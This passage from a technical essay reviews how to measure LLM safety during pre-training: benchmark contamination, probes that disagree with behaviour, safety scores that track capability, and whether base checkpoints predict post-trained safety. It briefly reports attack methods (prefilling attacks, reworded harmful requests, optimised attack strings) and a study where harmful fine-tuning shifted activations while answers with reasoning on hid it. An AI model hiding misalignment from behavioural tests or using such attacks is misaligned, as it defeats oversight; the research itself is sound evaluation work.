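General losses are unlikely to reveal contamination. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (2025) reports that deliberate contamination raised accuracy substantially but hardly changed perplexity.

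The more direct check is to test whether a model has memorised the benchmark items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) did this with base models by giving each one a few solved examples and one test question, then letting it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark. An item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any options and the reference answer, none of which had been in the prompt.

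| Base model | HumanEval | OpenBookQA | GSM8K | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

The percentages are the shares of items that leaked, and the averages cover 20 benchmarks. ERNIE-5.5-Flash goes from first place to last when leaked items count as wrong. This scoring probably overcorrects, since a model might have solved some of the leaked items without having seen them.

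The strict matching rule can also miss contamination. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval but more thorough tests and different reference solutions, yet only 6.1% of its items count as leaked for ERNIE-5.5-Flash. The model had evidently seen the problems but reproduced the HumanEval solutions. Paraphrases are even harder to find. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that reworded questions, fragments of solutions and online discussions can remain in the data even after a developer removes every exact copy.

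For the GSM8K example, the team should score the questions that the model can recite separately from the rest. If nearly all of the eight-point gain comes from recited questions, contamination is the likely cause. If scores on the other questions rose just as much, the model probably learned something, although paraphrases of those questions in the training data could have helped. Testing the model on new questions of the same kind, written after the team collected its training data, would settle most of the remaining doubt.

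Developers can also search the training data for benchmark questions. *HRM-Text* (2026) looked for runs of 13 or 20 tokens that a test question shared with its language models' training data, then compared scores on questions with more and less overlap. For the larger of its two models, it found a significant difference on one benchmark, DROP, with 13 tokens but not with 20. The comparison covered every benchmark for both models, so a single significant result could easily be due to chance.

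### Case four: a probe moves and behaviour holds

Suppose a probe's reading shifts by several times its usual variation while the toxicity score, the refusal rate and every loss slice stay the same. Training may have reorganised the activations in a way that has nothing to do with harm. Checking whether probes for unrelated properties and readings on harmless texts also shifted can reveal this. Alternatively, the model may have changed in a way that the behavioural tests don't detect.

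Kaplan found an example of the second kind. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before it answers, on 6,000 examples of medical advice, and varied the share that was subtly harmful. As this share grew, the model's activations moved steadily along directions associated with bad traits. Its answers hardly changed until the share reached 90%. When he switched the reasoning off, they changed much earlier:

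| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change with reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Change with reasoning off (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

The figures measure how much less often the model turned down power or resources it didn't need, compared with a model fine-tuned only on correct advice. Kaplan had read the activations with reasoning off, so part of the apparent conflict came from comparing those readings with answers given with reasoning on. Llama 3.1, which has no reasoning phase, showed no such conflict.

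A team can check this by repeating the behavioural tests in the setting where it read the probe, and in any other setting that users might choose. A pre-training checkpoint has no reasoning switch, but the team can vary the prompt format and decoding settings. It could also briefly fine-tune a copy on harmless instructions to see whether a difference appears.

It also matters how large a change the behavioural test could have missed. In Kaplan's comparison at a 75% harmful share with reasoning on, the questions about power and resources would usually have detected a change of 3.2 points, while the 35 harmful requests would have detected only changes of about 15 points or more. The refusal rate on those requests could therefore have changed by several points without the test showing it.

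### When a safety score tracks capability

Even a well-measured safety score may mostly reflect how capable the model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this on 26 chat models. They combined each model's results on benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K into one capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of results that varies most across models. They then computed the rank correlation between this score and the models' scores on each safety benchmark, where higher scores mean safer models.

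| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 81.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful choices in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Agreeing with the user's stated view | −66.8% |

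More capable models scored higher on TruthfulQA, so a rising curve may show little more than a model getting better at answering questions. They did worse on the sycophancy test, so a falling score there may be normal as models improve. The pattern was similar in base models, where the correlation with capability was 69.7% for TruthfulQA and −65.6% for sycophancy.

The correlations in the middle of the table are less certain. With only 26 models, a correlation of 28.5% is compatible with true values from roughly −10% to 60%. A low correlation also does not show that a test is good, as Ren and colleagues point out. A test that gave random scores would have a low correlation too.

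The study also compares finished models, and checkpoints of a single run may behave differently. For instance, Amber's apparent decline on TruthfulQA goes against the correlation across models.

Defenders of these benchmarks can reply that capability sometimes makes a model safer. A model that knows which cleaning products produce toxic gas when mixed gives safer advice than one that doesn't. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems cause fewer accidents, though malicious users could do more damage with them. They object to developers who present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

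A team looking for faults can account for differences in capability by plotting the safety score against the general loss instead of the training step. If an earlier run had a toxic fraction of 3% when its web loss was 2.5, and the new run has 4.5% at the same loss, greater capability is unlikely to explain the difference. The comparison requires both runs to use the same held-out text and tokenizer.

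### When a score chooses the checkpoint

Choosing the checkpoint with the best score makes that score misleading. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true toxic fraction of 4%, and a team scores each on a separate sample of 1,000 prompts. The lowest score will be about 3.0% on average, and with 100 checkpoints it will be about 2.4%. The chosen checkpoint is no less toxic than the others, and its score on new prompts will probably be about 4%. The team should therefore report the score from the new prompts.

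New prompts of the same kind won't solve the problem if months of decisions have favoured whatever raises the score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gives a possible example from coding. It tested two models on 89 tasks from a well-known benchmark and on slightly changed versions of the same tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The developers may have tuned the models to the familiar tasks, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder.

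Choosing among checkpoints may do less damage than training against a score, because picking one of 100 checkpoints is a single choice, while training adjusts the weights thousands of times. Olmo 2's results on held-out capability benchmarks also suggest this. A team can limit the damage further by using a safety score only to reject bad checkpoints and choosing among the rest on other grounds. It then has no reason to prefer a checkpoint with a toxic fraction of 2.4% to one with 2.9%, a difference that is probably noise.

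### Combining the readings in one gate

No published study appears to have tested a gate that combines toxicity, memorisation, probes and domain losses on pre-training checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues studied capability benchmarks. The sequential test covers changes in behaviour but was tried on finished models. Kaplan's design is the closest. He compared behaviour with internal readings at known doses of harmful data, but he also started from finished models and set no rule for stopping a run.

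The rule for combining the readings would strongly affect both false stops and missed faults. Suppose each of four measures has a 5% chance of a false alarm at any checkpoint. If one alarm is enough to stop the run, the chance of a false stop is about 19% per checkpoint. If the rule requires two alarms, the chance falls to about 1.4%, but a fault that affects only one measure won't stop the run. These figures assume that the measures are independent, which they probably aren't, since a change in the data mixture can move all four at once.

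To test such a gate, researchers would need healthy training runs and runs with known faults, such as a disabled toxicity filter or a skipped deduplication step. They would set the limits in advance, then count how many faults the gate caught, how long it took to catch them, and how often it stopped a healthy run. Even if the gate stopped none of 20 healthy runs, its true false-stop rate could still be as high as 14% per run. A tighter estimate would take more runs, so the first studies would probably have to use small models.

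## Whether a checkpoint's readings predict the finished model

A gate on a pre-training checkpoint applies to a model that almost nobody will use until it has gone through post-training. A reading from that checkpoint could still help a team find a fault in the training data, choose between checkpoints, or forecast how the finished assistant will behave. Each use needs its own evidence, because a reading that is good for one can be nearly useless for another.

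### Olmo 3 from base model to assistant

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested twelve released versions of the smaller Olmo 3 model: the base model and eleven post-trained ones. Each version responded once to each harmful request in two test sets, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. A judge model marked an answer as unsafe if it gave substantive help. Six of the versions form two branches: Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which writes out its reasoning first. Both branches went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning.

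| Model | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced nearly all of the fall in the unsafe rate. It is also the stage where the internal harm direction moved most in the exploratory probe study of the same model. Preference optimisation then raised the unsafe rate in both branches. Reinforcement learning lowered it on SORRY-Bench, but the final Instruct model still did worse than the supervised one. The gap between them is 0.9 points on SORRY-Bench, which could be chance, and 5 points on AILuminate's 1,200 requests, which is more than four standard errors. A team that had tested only the supervised model on AILuminate would have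 expected about half the final unsafe rate.

The other five versions, called RL-Zero, skipped supervised fine-tuning and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on different kinds of task. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench were 10.3% for instruction following, 20.2% for a mixture, 25.7% for code, 35.1% for mathematics and 55.7% for general tasks. The base model's unsafe rate was 39.0%, and the rates of all the versions trained from it ranged from 3.9% to 55.7%, depending on their later training.

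Latif and colleagues caution that the stages and branches differ in both data and objective, so the comparison can't show that reasoning training, or any other single ingredient, caused a difference. The base model's figure also isn't directly comparable with the others, because rambling instead of answering counts as safe. The study has only one base model, and testing whether a lower starting rate leads to a lower final one would take several, each given the same post-training.

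### Different base models, the same post-training

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, ran a similar experiment with models of 1.7 billion weights. They scored web text for safety from 0 (harmless) to 5, then had language models rewrite risky passages to explain the harm. They turned the worst passages into moral lessons and dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request. They also inserted a warning tag at random points in unsafe text.

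Maini and colleagues mainly measure the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that a model goes along with. For base models, they rewrote the prompts as openings for the model to complete. The standard base model had a rate of 44% and the safety-pretrained one 11%. After instruction tuning that included safety examples, every model scored near zero. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K's school arithmetic problems, and the difference came back, with rates of 38.8% for the standard model and 8.4% for the safety-pretrained one.

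So models that look equally safe after safety training can differ in how well that training survives later changes to their weights. Here the base reading gave information that the test after safety tuning did not. The paper is slightly inconsistent about how similar the models looked after safety tuning. It describes all the rates as near zero, but also says the standard model's rate nearly quadrupled after the arithmetic, which would put it at about 10% beforehand.

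The researchers also added their changes to the data one at a time and measured the attack success rate after the arithmetic training:

| Pre-training data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags | about 8% |

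Part of the last improvement probably comes from SafeBeam, a decoding method that discards continuations when the model gives the warning tag a high probability as the next token. Adding the tags only during fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) found a similar advantage to starting early. In a test environment called MedSafetyWorld, models whose pre-training data included safety reflections resisted attacks better than models trained on them only in post-training.

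The second row of the table shows that keeping only the safest text made the finished model slightly worse, which suggests that the cleanness of the data is not a reliable way to grade a run. The gap is only five points, and because each mixture has a single figure, some of it could be ordinary variation between training runs, but other experiments support the same conclusion.

### When the safety data enters the run

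Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same kinds of data but varied when they introduced the safety data. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Each model began with safe text only, and they added the safety data at the start, after 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never. They tested the models at three stages, with ordinary sampling and with SafeBeam.

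| Stage | Safest starting point, ordinary sampling | Safest starting point, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After arithmetic training | About 20% | 0% |

With ordinary sampling, the base model that saw only safe text was the least safe of the four. The ranking of the base models held up fairly well in later stages, since starting at 20% did well at every stage. However, three of the four runs used the same kind of data up to the 20% mark. A checkpoint from before then would have given about the same readings in all three, because the differences between the finished models arose later.

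Sam and colleagues also fitted linear probes to tell safe web text from unsafe. The probes separated the two best in models that had received safety data from the start of training, especially when that data included the tags. This ranking matches the results with SafeBeam, which relies on the model's ability to tell when the tag belongs, but not the results with ordinary sampling. A team that picked the model with the highest probe score would therefore have picked the safest one only if it also planned to deploy SafeBeam. Even then, the choice would depend on the threat, because the SafeBeam models given safety data from 20% or 60% of the way through training resisted text strings optimised by an algorithm to break each model better than the one given it from the start.

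Starting earlier also means using more safety data in total, so timing and quantity vary together. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety data did not consistently make the models safer. But their error bars for behaviour seem to come from repeated sampling of the same models, so they would not include variation between training runs.

### When the more toxic base model ends up less toxic

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* describes an experiment in which a higher toxicity reading went with a better result. The researchers trained models with 1 billion weights on a fixed amount of C4, a filtered collection of web pages, plus enough posts from the forum 4chan to make up between 0% and 25% of the data. They trained two models for each mixture. They then tried to make the models less toxic with methods that included a prompt asking for respectful text, supervised fine-tuning, preference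 optimisation, and steering, which shifts the activations away from a toxic direction as the model writes.

These are the toxicity scores on ToxiGen prompts, from 0 to 100:

| Treatment | No 4chan posts | 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
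| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Before treatment, the model trained with 4chan posts is more toxic than the model trained without them, but it is less toxic after every treatment. The difference is small enough to be noise after supervised fine-tuning, but it is more than 11 points after preference optimisation.

Across the mixtures, base toxicity rose with each addition up to 20%. After preference optimisation, the toxicity scores for the 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% mixtures were 38.9, 33.9, 27.5, 26.9 and 29.3. The rank correlation between base and final toxicity is −0.7. A team that chose the least toxic of these base models would have ended up with the most toxic finished model.

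The proposed explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. If toxic text is rare in the data, the toxic direction may overlap heavily with others, and pushing against it disturbs them too. In an experiment with very small artificial models, a pattern's direction overlapped less with the others as the model saw more examples of it. In the language models, probes for toxicity were on average about one percentage point more accurate with 25% 4chan posts in the training data than with none. This small difference doesn't prove that overlap is the cause.

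Strong steering also raised the loss on ordinary text, from 2.62 to 3.23 in the model with 4chan posts and from 2.60 to 2.88 in the clean one, so some of the very low toxicity may come from damaged text. Weak steering is the fairer comparison, because it left the two models with almost the same loss, 2.65 and 2.63. It is less clear whether the 4chan posts improved resistance to jailbreaks. Attacks on the strongly steered models succeeded 38.5% of the time with 4chan posts and 46% without, but with 200 prompts that difference could be chance. All of these models are small and were trained on less than 26 billion tokens, so 10% may not be the right amount for a large one.

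This can be reconciled with *Safety Pretraining*, where the base model with the lower attack success rate stayed safer, because a reading can be low for different reasons. A model may seldom produce toxic text because it has hardly seen any, or because its training data paired harmful material with reasons to avoid it. In both sets of experiments, the models that had seen only clean text were harder to make safe or keep safe.

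A lower toxicity score is therefore an improvement only if the model can still recognise toxicity. A team can check this by plotting the score beside a recognition test, such as asking the model to label ToxiGen statements. If both scores fall after a change in the data, the model may just have learned less about toxicity. I would not set a threshold for the recognition score yet, because in the timing study the models whose representations best separated toxic from non-toxic text were not the safest under ordinary sampling.

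### Finding a fault in the data

An unplanned rise in toxicity is still not safe to ignore. A reading can reveal a fault as long as it responds to the data, whatever happens to the model later. When 4chan posts made up 10% of the training data, the base model's score on RealToxicityPrompts rose by 15 points. But a filter failure would probably let through far less toxic text than this, or than Gehman and colleagues' toxic documents.

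*No Second Run* (2026) gives direct evidence from a full-size project, the training of 801-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, on 11.8 trillion tokens. Before the main run, the team trained two pilot models and had AI agents look for odd patterns in their output. Given only the prompt "deepseek", a pilot model wrote what looked like a secret access key and then repeated a block of configuration settings until it reached the length limit. The agents wrote a detector for the pattern, ran it over all 1,053 subsets of the training data, and traced the fault to configuration files that a cleaning step had missed. They traced advertisements in the output to low-quality web pages in the same way. People decided which cases to investigate first and approved each fix.

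The team found the leaked key by reading the model's output. A toxicity score would have missed it, so a sample of raw output should accompany the scores. *No Second Run* says that the team re-evaluated the model after each fix, but it doesn't report how many alarms were false or how many faults the agents missed, so readers can't work out an error rate for this kind of check.

### Ranking checkpoints

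The same project tested whether base scores rank checkpoints in the same order as scores after fine-tuning. The team briefly fine-tuned 23 checkpoints on a supervised dataset of 6.33 billion tokens and compared their average benchmark scores before and after. The rank correlation was 0.796 for the 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.438 for the 10 later ones. With only ten checkpoints, 0.438 is compatible with no relationship. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens of training, the base scores stayed roughly flat while the scores after fine-tuning rose from 70.5 to 72.9. A team that watched only the base scores might have stopped the run too early.

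In these data, a checkpoint's training step predicts its rank after fine-tuning better than its own score does. Sorting the checkpoints by step alone gives a rank correlation of about 0.96 with the fine-tuned scores in both groups, so the latest checkpoint was the best guess for the highest average capability. The benchmarks did not cover safety. The team also fine-tuned each checkpoint only once, so small differences between neighbouring checkpoints mean little.

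The latest checkpoint is not always the best for safety. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracked Olmo 3 and Apertus with simple tests in which copying a pattern gives the wrong answer. One test lists sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3, followed by a sum whose answer breaks the sequence. The larger Olmo 3 model got 81% of these right at 2.17 trillion tokens, none at 2.19 trillion and 82% at 2.21 trillion. Over the same run, the loss fell smoothly and scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable.

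The researchers then chose one checkpoint that did well on these tests, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that did badly, at 4.9 trillion. They post-trained both on the same 49,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 safety examples, then tried prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. The earlier checkpoint scored 53% for robustness and the later one 21%. The earlier one also did better than the final pre-training and mid-training checkpoints. After separate training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, against 29.8% for the later one.

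In another experiment, they fine-tuned a series of checkpoints on insecure computer code, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Some checkpoints became more likely to choose misaligned answers, while others became slightly safer, and the effect changed direction repeatedly over the run. This is as troubling for a gate as the earlier finding, because the same fine-tuning can have opposite effects on different checkpoints and their losses don't predict the difference.

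Wen and colleagues chose checkpoints for their extreme results, and their tests often disagreed. Even two tests based on film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43 across checkpoints. Their work is good evidence that a checkpoint's loss and benchmark scores can miss something important, but weaker evidence that these particular tests would find the best checkpoint in another run. They did not try using toxicity scores this way.

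Giving each candidate the same brief post-training and testing the results is a more reliable way to rank them. One pass through the fine-tuning data for 801-30B-A3B used about 0.05% as many tokens as the full pre-training run, so a team could do this for a handful of checkpoints. Adding safety examples and a second round of harmless fine-tuning would also reveal the kind of difference that Maini and colleagues found. Each candidate needs more than one fine-tuning run, because a single result may be due to luck.

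### Forecasting deployed behaviour

Base models are a poor guide to exactly what post-training will change. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) tried to predict which individual problems a model would get better at. The best signal from the base model correlated with the actual gains at 0.28 for one base model and 0.16 for another. The gains of a different, already post-trained version of the same base model were a better predictor, at 0.37 and 0.28, but still a weak one. These were tests of capability, and harmful behaviour may be easier or harder to predict.

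Biderman and colleagues could predict only some of the text that a finished base model would memorise. The post-training studies above did not measure how much of that text an assistant would still reproduce.

A finished model's safety depends on how it is run and how requests are worded, so a checkpoint has no single level of safety to predict. Latif and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with reasoning mode off and on. In the 1.7-billion-weight model, unsafe answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8% when it reasoned first, with no change to the weights. Rewording the requests had a much larger effect. A small Qwen2.5 model complied with 13.1% of harmful requests in their original form and with 91.5% in the most effective of the 20 styles tested. The higher figure is a worst case rather than a typical rate, but no toxicity score from a base checkpoint could have predicted both.

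A usable forecast would have to specify the post-training, the decoding method and the kinds of prompt users will send. A team that keeps its post-training recipe fixed from one model to the next could build a basis for such forecasts by recording each base model's reading and the finished model's results under the same conditions. Three or four models would still be too few to set a limit on the base reading with any confidence.
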